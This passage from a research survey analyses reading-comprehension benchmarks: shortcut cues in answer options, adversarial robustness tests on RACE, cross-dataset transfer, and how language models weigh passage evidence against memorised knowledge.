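3. If any one of the five models got a question right all four times, the question went into the easy set.
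4. The remaining questions became the hard set.

This gave 440 easy questions and 560 hard ones. Yu and colleagues tested larger models on both sets, then repeated the test with models trained on RACE before ReClor. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers on easy questions, then on hard ones.

| | Options only | Full input | Full input, trained on RACE first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 69.3 / 21.3 | 72.0 / 32.3 | 73.9 / 39.3 |
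| XLNet-large | 66.1 / 24.6 | 75.7 / 40.5 | 77.7 / 50.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 69.5 / 22.5 | 75.5 / 40.0 | 78.9 / 54.3 |
| Graduate students | – | 57.1 / 67.2 | – |

After training on RACE, RoBERTa scored 65.1% overall, slightly above the students' 63.0%, but it scored 13 points below them on the hard questions. The gap between the students' scores on easy and hard questions means little, because only ten students took part and each answered ten questions. They correctly answered 24 of 42 easy questions and 39 of 58 hard ones.

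Giving RoBERTa the passage and question raised its score by only 6 points on the easy set but by 17.5 on the hard set. It scored 40% on the hard set, up from less than 25% with the options alone. Yu and colleagues describe performance on the hard set as close to random guessing, which is true of their weakest models but too harsh for RoBERTa.

The split also makes the hard set look harder than it is. Yu and colleagues calculated that a model guessing at random would get a question right four times in a row only 0.39% of the time, but four training runs on the same data are not independent guesses. Even if length were unrelated to the answer, a model that always chose the longest option would get about a quarter of the questions right, and it would get the same ones right in all four runs. Those questions would go into the easy set, leaving the hard set with a larger share of questions where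 the model's preferred option is wrong. This would explain why the larger models scored below 25% on the hard set when given only the options.

The hard set therefore consists of questions that none of the five small models could consistently answer from the options alone. A stronger model might still find clues they missed, or match words between the options and the passage. A model that answers an easy question correctly may have followed the argument rather than used a shortcut. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) still includes ReClor in a benchmark for models that reason at length before answering.

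### Four attacks on RACE

*Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents four altered versions of the RACE test set, together called AdvRACE.

- **Added sentences.** A program like AddSent joins an altered question to a wrong option and inserts the result at a random place in the passage, twice per item.
- **Misspellings.** A program swaps two neighboring letters inside important words, so that "parking" becomes "pakring".
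- **Extracted options.** A model trained to find answers in passages picks three phrases from the passage to replace the wrong options.
- **Generated options.** A language model writes three new wrong options from the passage and the question.

| Test set (% correct) | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | ALBERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 86.0 | 100.0 |
| Added sentences | 25.5 | 54.1 | 62.3 | 69.2 | 89.8 |
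| Misspellings | 48.8 | 63.4 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 94.0 |
| Extracted options | 32.9 | 44.0 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 95.9 |
| Generated options | 56.3 | 64.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 | 93.9 |

To check that the altered questions were still answerable, professional annotators answered 50 questions from each set and could mark any of them "unanswerable". They judged at least 49 of the 50 answerable in every set. This check may have been too lenient, because the annotators also judged all 50 original RACE questions answerable. That would be extremely unlikely if 18% of RACE questions had no single correct answer, as Berzak and colleagues' judges thought.

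Some of the replacement options also look right. In one passage, a boy cries over the "zeroes" on his Chinese spelling test. Asked why he arrived home in tears, the model chose the extracted option "'zeroes' on his Chinese spelling test" and lost the point, because the recorded answer is that he failed the Chinese exam. The drop in scores on extracted options therefore probably overstates how badly the models read.

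The replacement options also created a new shortcut. When Si and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the options alone, it scored 39.8% on original RACE, 73.8% with extracted wrong options and 83.7% with generated ones. It had probably learned to distinguish options written by teachers from those produced by a program. The models in the table were not trained on such options, so this does not invalidate their scores, but high scores from models trained on AdvRACE are hard to trust.

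Training on the added sentences raised RoBERTa's score on that test from 62.3% to 88.0%, but the model had apparently learned to reject whatever option appeared next to a copy of the question. When Si and colleagues made the items easier by adding the question and the correct answer to the passage instead, ordinary RoBERTa scored 95.8% and the retrained model scored 19.7%.

### Artifacts, memory or a good guess at the question?

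Language models older than GPT-5 could also choose answers from the options alone. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models, including Llama 2, a few solved examples and then options without questions. On three tests of knowledge and common sense, in 11 of 12 cases, the models scored higher than they would have by always choosing the most common answer letter, once by 33 percentage points.

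The first explanation tested was that the models had memorized the test. The researchers gave the models each question with four blank options, four copies of the right answer, or no options at all, so that only a remembered answer letter could help. The models did barely better than the baseline in one case and no better in the others. This is good evidence that they hadn't memorized the answer letters, but they could still have remembered the wording of the answers.

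The second possible explanation was that the options contained artifacts, accidental clues such as a word that usually marks a wrong answer. On two of the tests, the models did worse when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four together. Clues in single options therefore could not explain the whole score, and the models were probably comparing the options.

The third possible explanation was that the models worked out the missing question. The researchers had Llama 2 write a likely question for each set of options and then answer it. They examined 50 cases where this led to the right answer. In 43, one of the options answered the invented question, and 42% of those questions matched the original in meaning. When the chosen answer was wrong, none of the invented questions matched the original. Inferring the question explains some of the successes, but artifacts may explain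 others.

Newer models seem to infer the question more often. In *BenchMarker* (2026), Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answer items using only the options and guess the missing question. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if the models chose the right answer but guessed a different question. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models could answer 83% of items from the options, but only 6% had a shortcut by this definition.

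A model that remembers an item can also reproduce its question, so the drop from 83% to 6% doesn't settle the dispute. BenchMarker found 47% of the TruthfulQA items online. Better evidence that shortcuts matter little comes from ten models tested with the questions included. Across 12 benchmarks, they answered about 77% of items correctly whether or not the items had a shortcut, and removing the shortcut items did not change the models' ranking.

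Using a language model to write harder options can cause other problems. MMLU-Pro added such options to the academic test MMLU. BenchMarker's automated judges found implausible wrong options in 7% of MMLU items and 17% of MMLU-Pro items, and more than one right answer in 10% and 22%. For example, one item's official answer is "zero", but an added option that is marked wrong, "does not change", is also right.

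None of the 12 benchmarks in BenchMarker or the three in *Artifacts or Abduction* tests reading from a passage, so these results do not show how well GPT-5 would score on RACE if it saw only the answer options. *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items* (2024) gave people and GPT-4 reading questions with and without the text, and found that GPT-4 agreed with people well enough to stand in for them.

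In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, average accuracy on questions about a single document fell from 73% to 31% without the document. The questions that remained answerable were mostly about well-known facts, such as the 2030 target date for malaria goals. Without the document, one model said there were "many" obstacles, but the document named two.

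## Why do systems trained on one dataset fail on another?

Many of the clues in multiple-choice tests come from the habits of the people who wrote the questions. The writers of another dataset will have other habits, so a model that depends on these clues should do worse there. To check this, researchers train a model on dataset A, test it on dataset B in the same format, and compare its score with that of a similar model trained on B.

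In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) trained a separate BERT model on each of five extractive datasets and tested all five models on every dataset, measuring F1. They converted the data to SQuAD 2.0 format, which includes unanswerable questions. One dataset, QuAC, consists of questions that one crowdworker asked another in a conversation about a Wikipedia article.

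| Trained on | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

Scores are fairly compared within a column, where every model is tested on the same questions. On NewsQA, the model trained on NewsQA scored 60.1 and the one trained on SQuAD scored 41.1, so training on a different dataset lowered the score by 19 points. Comparing scores within a row is misleading because some test sets are harder than others. The SQuAD model scored only 20.2 on QuAC, but even the QuAC model scored only 33.3, partly because Sen and Saffari left out the earlier turns of each conversation.

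On each dataset, the model trained on that dataset did best. The models trained on TriviaQA, NewsQA and Natural Questions scored between 49.8 and 53.5 on SQuAD 2.0. A program that always abstained would score about 50, because about half of the test questions have no answer. A model could therefore reach such scores by abstaining most of the time, though Sen and Saffari took them as a sign that SQuAD is a fairly easy test.

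### Ten datasets, then eighteen

In *MultiQA*, Talmor and Berant (2019) had already run a larger version of this test on ten datasets. They took 75,000 training questions from each large dataset so that size would not affect the comparison. Even with the best other training set for each test, exact-match scores were on average 31.5% lower than after training on the target dataset. *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019) found similar failures in models trained on SQuAD, and distinguished learning a task from learning a dataset.

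Models transferred best between similar datasets. BERT scored 78.0% on SQuAD after training on SQuAD and 60.4% after training on NewsQA, whose questions were also written by crowdworkers about a single document. It scored 23.3% after training on SearchQA, which pairs questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with search result snippets. Similarly, training on questions written to fool a model mainly helped on other adversarial tests.

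TriviaQA allowed a cleaner comparison because Talmor and Berant had several kinds of passage for the same questions. BERT scored 60.7% on passages made of Google snippets if it had trained on such snippets, but 48.4% if it had trained on the same questions with Wikipedia articles. Changing only the kind of training passage therefore lowered the score by about 12 points.

Talmor and Berant were less convincing about WikiHop, where the best transferred score was 12.6%. A little further training on WikiHop raised this to about 50%, and they attributed the low initial score to WikiHop's artificial questions alone. But BERT scored 52.9% when trained only on WikiHop, so training on the other datasets had not helped. Since Chen and Durrett's network had done well on WikiHop without any passages, BERT may have just learned the dataset's shortcuts from the extra training.

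Training on a mixture of datasets helped. When Talmor and Berant increased the mixture from 37,000 questions to 375,000, scores on five unseen datasets rose by 26% on average. A larger BERT model trained on the full mixture scored 73.1 F1 on AddSent, compared with 66.3 without the mixture, although it had not trained on AddSent's distractor sentences. Either the variety of the questions or their number could explain these gains.

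*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) turned the test into a competition with 18 datasets. Ten teams trained systems on six of them, including SQuAD, and the organizers scored the systems on the other twelve. The teams had sample questions from six of the twelve and did not know what the other six would be. Every answer had to be a span of text from the passage, so the organizers removed the answer options from RACE, for example.

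The organizers' own BERT system averaged 61.8 F1 on the twelve unfamiliar datasets and 76.3 on new questions from the six training datasets. The winner, Baidu's D-Net, averaged 72.5 and 84.1. D-Net scored much higher on both, but its gap between them was still 11.6 points, compared with 14.5 for the BERT system. The top three teams all used XLNet, a stronger pretrained model than BERT. One team instead trained its system so that a second network could not predict which dataset a question came from. This added 1.9 points to a small BERT model but only 0.4 to a large one.

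These gaps reflect more than unfamiliarity. D-Net scored 68.9 on the six datasets with sample questions and 76.1 on the six secret ones, presumably because the secret ones were easier. Fisch and colleagues also trained their BERT system on the sample questions from each dataset in turn. The system gained 4.6 points on average but still trailed D-Net on five of the six, so unfamiliarity explained only part of its weakness.

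### New questions in the style of SQuAD

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues changed only the source of the passages to isolate the effect of the text. They repeated SQuAD's collection procedure with the same interface and instructions, and gathered about 8,000 to 10,000 questions from each of four sources: Wikipedia articles that SQuAD had not used, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They then tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new questions without retraining.

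A lower score on a new test set can have several causes. Let L be a model's error, S the old test set and S′ the new one. D stands for all the questions that SQuAD's procedure could have produced, and D′ for all those that the new procedure could have produced. Then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The difference between a model's score on the original SQuAD test set (S) and its expected score on other questions from the same distribution (D) measures overfitting to the test set. Teams had compared their models on the same SQuAD questions for years, so the winning models might have suited those particular questions. The difference between D and the expected score on questions about the new text (D′) measures the effect of changing the text. The difference between D′ and the score on the new test set (S′) is due to luck in the choice of new questions, and on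 the new Wikipedia set it was only about 0.6 F1 points either way.

For the new Wikipedia questions, the distribution D′ is almost the same as the original distribution D, so a large drop in scores would have suggested overfitting. Scores changed by only 1.5 points on average. XLNet, the top model, fell from 95.1 to 92.3, but human scores fell almost as much, from 95.1 to 92.4, and overfitting to the old test can't explain the human drop. Miller and colleagues reasonably concluded that there was no evidence of overfitting.

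That leaves the text as the main explanation for the larger drops elsewhere. The models lost an average of 3.8 points on the *New York Times*, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon, while people lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0. These people were some of the researchers, who had practiced on 500 SQuAD questions, so they were a stronger comparison than ordinary crowdworkers. Better models lost less, with BiDAF falling by 21.0 points on Amazon reviews and BERT by 11.9.

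### Shortcuts, unfamiliar text or answer length

Miller and colleagues showed that changing the text is enough to lower scores, but they could not explain why. They tested whether Reddit and Amazon had more of the kinds of questions that are hard for models. Adjusting for the mix of answer types explained only a small part of the drop, and adjusting for the kind of reasoning explained almost none. These results don't rule out shortcuts, because word matching might work less well on a rambling review than on an encyclopedia article, whatever type of answer the question needs.

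Sen and Saffari found a clearer case of a shortcut specific to one dataset. They negated every test question, so that "Who was the Norse leader" became "Who wasn't the Norse leader". The model trained on Natural Questions usually kept its old answer. The SQuAD model did so less than 3% of the time, probably because it had learned to abstain when it saw "n't" rather than to understand negation. In the SQuAD 2.0 training data, 85% of questions containing "n't" have no answer. In Natural Questions the figure is 37%, so the same rule would often fail there.

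Other shortcuts work on many datasets. Sen and Saffari tested five models and found that when a question shared more words with its passage, more of the models answered it correctly if it was answerable, but fewer recognized when it was unanswerable. A shortcut that works on both the training dataset and a new one raises the model's score on the new one, so a high score there doesn't prove that the model understands the passage either.

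Sen and Saffari also corrupted the data, but those results are harder to interpret. Shuffling the sentences in the test passages lowered the SQuAD model's score by 5 points and the TriviaQA model's by 20. TriviaQA's passages are much longer, which may explain the larger drop. When the questions were removed, the SQuAD model still scored 49.5, but it would have scored as well by always abstaining.

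In another experiment, Sen and Saffari replaced 90% of the answers in the training data with random phrases from the passage. The SQuAD model still scored 32.1 F1 on answerable questions, compared with 78.5 after normal training. They inferred that some questions must be trivial. The inference is weak, because the model still had thousands of correct examples in the remaining 10%, and it couldn't learn a consistent wrong rule from random errors.

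Differences in answer length between datasets can lower a model's score even when it has understood the passage. The average recorded answer has 3 words in SQuAD and 14 in QuAC. If a model trained on SQuAD picks out the three essential words of a 14-word QuAC answer, its precision is 1 and its recall is 3/14, so its F1 is only 0.35.

Lyu, Foster and Graham (2022), in *Extending the Scope of Out-of-Domain*, tested this within single datasets. They split the training questions of SQuAD and NewsQA by answer length and trained BERT on each part. Models trained on long answers did much better than models trained on short answers when tested on long answers, and much worse when tested on short ones. Splitting the questions by passage length or question length made no lasting difference.

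Answer length probably matters a lot for transfer to QuAC, but much less for the drop on Amazon reviews, where the annotators followed SQuAD's instructions. Small differences in where an answer begins and ends can still affect exact match. XLNet lost 40 points of exact match on the *New York Times* questions but only about 10 points of F1, so many of its new errors must have overlapped with the right answer. A variant of XLNet did not have this large drop in exact match.

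### Answering without a training set

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) compared more than 350 models, including some that answer from a prompt, on SQuAD and 15 other datasets. They called a model robust if it scored higher on the other datasets than fully fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score typically do. Model size and design made little difference to robustness, and training methods meant to increase it did not help.

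Models given only a prompt, with or without a few solved examples, were more robust. The best model prompted with examples scored more than ten points below the top SQuAD model on SQuAD, but did about as well on the other datasets. Its robustness therefore came mostly from avoiding gains that applied only to SQuAD, not from better reading. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of SQuAD questions used to fine-tune GPT-style models from 16 to 1,024, the models improved on SQuAD but became less robust.

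Two years later, Fischer, Fürst and colleagues (2024), in *Question*, found a similar pattern with larger models. Llama 3.1 70B, prompted with one example, scored 73.7 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, while a RoBERTa model trained on that dataset scored 82.4. On samples from five other datasets, Llama beat RoBERTa and two other fine-tuned models on three. Part of Llama's deficit on SQuAD 2.0 came from wordy answers. On questions that had an answer, it scored 65.8 F1 but only 32.6 exact match.

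Transfer from dataset A to dataset B can be measured only if a model has been trained on A. Either dataset may also have appeared in a language model's pretraining text or, as with Flan-T5, in its later training. A low score on B can therefore no longer be attributed to training on A, and a high score doesn't show that the model generalized to unfamiliar data. The transfer problem returns when someone fine-tunes a language model on a single dataset. *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, or on mathematics or programming problems, lowered its scores on general tests such as MMLU.

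Researchers can still change the text and see whether a model's answers change. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced benchmark passages with edited versions from Wikipedia's revision history, keeping only questions whose recorded answer still appeared in the passage. On SQuAD as a whole, the edits lowered encoder models' F1 scores by less than 2%. The researchers then selected 234 questions on which the edits had caused encoder models to fail and gave them to language models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 85.9%, and Qwen2.5-14B's from 92.3% to 81.6%.

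When people checked 210 similar failures, they judged that the edits had made 14% of the questions invalid. If the same share of the 234 questions is invalid, that could account for all of GPT-4o's loss. Edits that caused failures were also more likely to have changed the sentence containing the answer. That sentence was unchanged in only 34.5% of the answerable cases where an edit caused a failure, compared with 71.5% of those that every encoder model got right before and after the edit. The language models may also have lost some accuracy because they had memorized the original wording in training.

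## Do models read the passage or recall the answer?

A language model trained on Wikipedia may be able to answer a question about a Wikipedia passage without reading the passage. If the passage is accurate, recalling the answer and reading it there lead to the same response, so an ordinary benchmark score doesn't show which the model did. In 2015, Hermann and colleagues replaced names with markers to prevent recall, but SQuAD, HotpotQA and most later datasets kept the real names.

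### Three ways to be right without reading

The question itself may contain a cue to the answer. A yes-or-no question gives a guesser an even chance, and a question about which of two rivers is longer includes both possible answers. Question-only baselines like those of 2018 detect such cues, as long as researchers compare the score with the one expected from guessing.

A model may also have learned the answer in training. Many web pages state that the United States fought Germany in the First World War, and a model that has learned this can answer the question however it is worded. To detect this, researchers ask the question without the passage, or change the answer in the passage and check whether the model's answer changes too.

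A model may also have seen the test item during training, along with the recorded answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorization narrowly, as near-exact retrieval of text seen before, which typically works only if the wording changes very little. Rewording the question is therefore one way to test for memorization. Searching the training data for the item is more direct, but most leading developers don't publish their data.

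Sufficiently recent text rules out both kinds of memory. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) asked GPT-4o about news articles from March 2024. The model answered 8.8% of the questions correctly without the article and 97.1% with it. On Olympic records, which it could have learned in training, the figures were 62.8% and 92.1%.

### Scores without the passage

*Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) tested four language models from the OLMo family on questions without their passages. The models have 7 to 13 billion parameters, and their training data is public. They answered 2.4% to 5.8% of the SQuAD 1.1 questions correctly and 2.8% to 9.3% of the HotpotQA questions. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, they scored between 36% and 61%.

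On BoolQ, a coin toss would score about 50%, and always giving the more common answer would do at least as well. Three of the four models scored below 50%, probably because the prompt let them answer "unanswerable". That option also explains their scores of 52% to 56% on SQuAD 2.0, where abstaining is right about half the time.

*LastingBench* (2025) reports much higher HotpotQA scores for other models. Without the passages, GPT-4o got 41% exact match, DeepSeek-V3 39% and Qwen2.5-7B 26%. Size can't explain the whole difference, since Qwen2.5-7B is about as large as the smaller OLMo models. The OLMo models probably often abstained when invited to, and a score without the passage partly measures how often a model guesses instead of abstaining.

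HotpotQA asks about facts in Wikipedia, which a model can learn without ever seeing HotpotQA, so these scores aren't the strong evidence that *LastingBench* takes them to be that models memorized parts of the datasets. GPT-4o's lower score of 27% on MuSiQue doesn't show whether it memorized the data either, since MuSiQue's builders had discarded questions that models could answer without the passages. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) turned off web search for several current AI agents, and they still answered an average of 38.9% of questions on four search benchmarks correctly in at least one of four attempts. It counts this as knowledge the agents already had, but notes that it doesn't prove memorization.

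Some benchmark builders now remove questions that models can answer without the passage. *RECON* (2026), which tests memory over long case files, gave GPT-5.1 and two smaller models all 1,604 candidate questions without the files and flagged any question that at least two of them got right. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026) found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer 39% to 41% of its multiple-choice questions from a film's title and year, compared with 25% for guessing. It then dropped 151 of the 779 questions to bring the average down to 25%. As with earlier filtered datasets, the low score holds only for the models used as filters.

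### As passages drift from the training text

In the OLMo study, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro mainly examined whether a model does worse the more a passage differs from the version it saw in training. They used six datasets and eight models with public training data.

1. As in their earlier study, they took edited versions of each passage from Wikipedia's revision history and, for extractive questions, checked that a recorded answer was still there.
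2. For each model, they removed the questions it could answer without the passage.
3. They looked up the article with the same title in the model's training data. A separate network turned the texts into vectors, and the researchers recorded the highest similarity between the edited passage and the training text.
4. They sorted the passages into ten bins by similarity and calculated the model's accuracy in each.

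Accuracy generally fell as similarity fell. On BoolQ, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 71.1% on passages with similarity above 0.9 and 12.5% on those between 0.1 and 0.2. In linear fits averaged over models, each 0.1 drop in similarity lowered accuracy by about 6.7 points on BoolQ, 8.4 on SQuAD 2.0 and 2.4 on HotpotQA. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

To check whether the edits had simply made the passages worse, Wu and colleagues had doctoral students answer questions from every bin. The students' accuracy did not consistently fall. The researchers also searched the training data for the edited passages, in case the models had already seen them, and found fewer than 9% word for word in any model's data. These results are decent evidence that the models depended on having seen similar text.

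The drop to 12.5% is less dramatic than it looks, though, because the researchers had removed every question that a model got right without the passage. On the remaining questions, a model that ignored the passage and repeated its first answer would score 0%, not 50%. OLMo 2 may therefore have repeated its first answer, or abstained, when it couldn't use the passage. A similarity below 0.2 also implies an almost complete rewrite, and for BoolQ the researchers filtered out only very short passages, with no automatic check that the rewritten passage still supported the answer. All eight models were small and much less capable than the leading models of 2025, whose training data is not public.

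### Replacing the answer in the passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, tested for recall by altering passages to contradict the answers a model might remember. One question was who the US fought in World War I. In the original passage, the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, and in the altered one, it declared war on Taiwan. A model that relies on the passage should answer "Taiwan", but their model still answered "Germany".

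Their program replaced each name, date or number that answered a question with another of the same type from the same dataset. They then took the questions that a model had answered correctly on the original passage and counted how often it gave the original answer (*o*) or the substitute (*s*) on the altered one. The memorization ratio is

M = *o* / (*o* + *s*)

If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions, the substitute to 50 and something else to 30, M is 20/(20 + 50), or about 29%. M excludes answers that were neither the original nor the substitute, and these were common. For example, the model answered "the oiled bird" when told that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile".

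The main model was T5, which generates its answers instead of copying a span from the passage. Longpre and colleagues trained it on Natural Questions twice, once normally and once with altered passages added. The last column gives its exact-match scores on unaltered questions without and with the added passages.

| Test questions | M, normal training (%) | M, altered passages added (%) | Exact match (%) |
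|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 29.5 | 2.6 | 70.9 → 64.9 |
| New, but with answers seen in training | 27.1 | 1.9 | 62.7 → 64.2 |
| New, with new answers | 1.5 | 0.0 | 32.9 → 40.0 |
| NewsQA | 9.3 | 0.6 | 21.4 → 25.8 |

T5 rarely recalled an answer that it had not seen during fine-tuning, so most of what it recalled seems to have come from the dataset's training questions, many of which resemble the test questions, rather than from general knowledge picked up in pretraining. Recall also increased with model size. For questions in the first two rows, M rose from below 15% for a T5 with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

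An extractive RoBERTa model almost never gave the original answer, because it can only copy from the passage and the answer was no longer there. At least 15% of the time, it picked an answer that was neither the original nor the substitute. Some of these errors may come from the program that altered the passages, since people asked to find the answer picked the substitute in only 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% agreement on the originals.

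Training also affected how much a model relied on memory. T5 was trained with one search result per question, which often lacked the answer, and it relied more on memory when the search results were worse. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested a model trained with many passages per question and found a memorization ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions. A model is less likely to learn to ignore passages if the ones it trains on usually contain the answer.

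### Later models and false passages

Wu, Wu and Zou altered documents to varying degrees. One document correctly gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 30 mg, while GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document. When they changed the dose in the document to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg. When they changed it to 300 mg, GPT-4o went back to 20 mg.

Across 1,294 questions on drugs, sports, news and other subjects, the six models from 2024 were much more likely to accept a false document than to reject a true one.

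| Model | Own answer right, followed the false document (%) | Document right, kept own false answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 5.7 |

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam et al., 2024) suggests that models may rely on recall even when the passage contradicts what they learned in training. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues took school science questions and had a language model write several paragraphs of fabricated evidence for a wrong option, such as that wood is magnetic. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage. When it was given the fabricated passage and told to use only the information in it, GPT-4o chose the answer that the passage supported 47.5% of the time. People chose that answer 95% of the time on a sample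 of the questions.

The two results are compatible. In *ClashEval*, models were less likely to follow a document when they were already confident of their own answer and when the document's claim was further from the truth. FaithEval's questions cover facts that nearly every model knows, and its passages are flatly wrong about them.

More recent open models still have trouble with such passages. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 of them, counting models with and without step-by-step reasoning separately. With reasoning, Qwen3.6-27B answered 89.6% of questions correctly from accurate passages and 54.2% from versions of the passages with a false answer. Gemma 4 31B fell from 85.5% to 42.1%.

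Some of these losses come from abstention rather than recall. Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 82.7% to 39.2%, and about three-quarters of that drop came from answering "I don't know" more often. Qwen3.6-27B's abstentions barely increased, so nearly all of its loss came from wrong answers.

*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) compares only the probabilities that Qwen3-8B gives to the two competing answers, so abstention doesn't affect the result. The passage's answer was more probable for 88% of 400 questions from NQ-Swap, a set of passages with substituted answers. When the researchers scrambled one component of the network's activity in layers 20 to 23, that share fell to 37%, while accuracy on simple factual questions without a passage barely changed. Following a passage therefore seems to depend on parts of the network that recall doesn't need.

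### When is it right to trust memory?

A model that rejects a passage claiming that wood is magnetic may still have understood it. *ClashEval* counts following a false document as an error, while *FaithEval* counts it as correct, so the same behavior can raise one score and lower the other. The stakes are clearer in medicine, where few people would want a model to recommend a dangerous dose because of a misprint in a document. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues built a set of clinical questions with counterfactual evidence to study what models do when the evidence conflicts with their prior knowledge or safety rules.

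The objection is weaker when the prompt tells the model which source to use. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", before a question and varied the instructions. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. The first two columns cover 450 questions and the last two cover 100, apparently excluding replies that gave neither answer.

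| Model | No instruction (%) | Model had already answered (%) | "Only" the document (%) | "Your own knowledge" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |

The instruction made far more difference than anything else in the study. GPT-5.5 and Claude could evidently tell the document's answer from their own and give whichever the prompt asked for. But the test requires very little reading, since the false sentence is short and states the answer in almost the same words as the question. The models also didn't know many of the answers (GPT-5.5 got 62% right unaided), so in those cases they had no correct answer to recall in place of the false one.

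Instructions worked less well with full passages. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) used the same conflicts in several tasks, and later added GPT-5.2. When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower if the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted what it had learned in training, such as that a dance party carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. Such conflicts made little difference when the task was just to copy the relevant sentence, so the models could find the statement but were less reliable at using it.

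When told to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. The last figure needs some caution because the plausible contradictions came from datasets whose questions have more than one acceptable answer, so a model that changes its answer has not necessarily been misled.

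A judge model's memory can also distort the grading. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a passage about treating toothache at home recommends sandpaper and motor oil. A model faithfully repeated this, and GPT-4o, the judge, marked the response wrong because the advice was harmful. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than the graders agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Zhang and colleagues also used a language model as the judge, so some of the losses they measured on false passages may come from the judge's memory.

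### Removing the evidence

Researchers can avoid creating a conflict between the passage and the model's memory by deleting the answer instead of falsifying it. Zhang and colleagues had a language model remove or blur the key information in SQuAD passages, and two students checked the results. Zhang and colleagues prompted models to answer from the passage alone or reply "I don't know".

Most of the 39 models too often answered questions whose evidence had been removed. On SQuAD, Gemma 4 31B answered 20.0% of these questions, while Qwen3.6-27B answered 26.3% without reasoning and 54.5% with it. In most model families, larger models were more likely to produce the recorded answer without the evidence, which suggests recall. Rates were higher on multi-hop questions, reaching 79.1% for Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning, but the researchers had replaced only one of the supporting facts for those questions.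 The answer may still have been in another paragraph, where a model could find it using the single-paragraph shortcut known from HotpotQA.

*LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) adds passages about imaginary facts as a control, since no model can have learned them. Some passages present a claim only as a supposition, so the model should abstain. If a model relies only on the passage, it will abstain equally often whether the claim is true, false or imaginary. Abstaining less often when the claim is true means the model is drawing on memory.

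Training a model to abstain can create a new shortcut. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer multi-hop questions that came with their evidence and to refuse SQuAD questions that did not. Afterward, it answered 63.4% of the multi-hop questions with missing evidence and refused 61.7% of the SQuAD questions it could have answered. Swapping the datasets' roles in training reversed the errors. The model had apparently learned to recognize the dataset instead of checking the passage for evidence.

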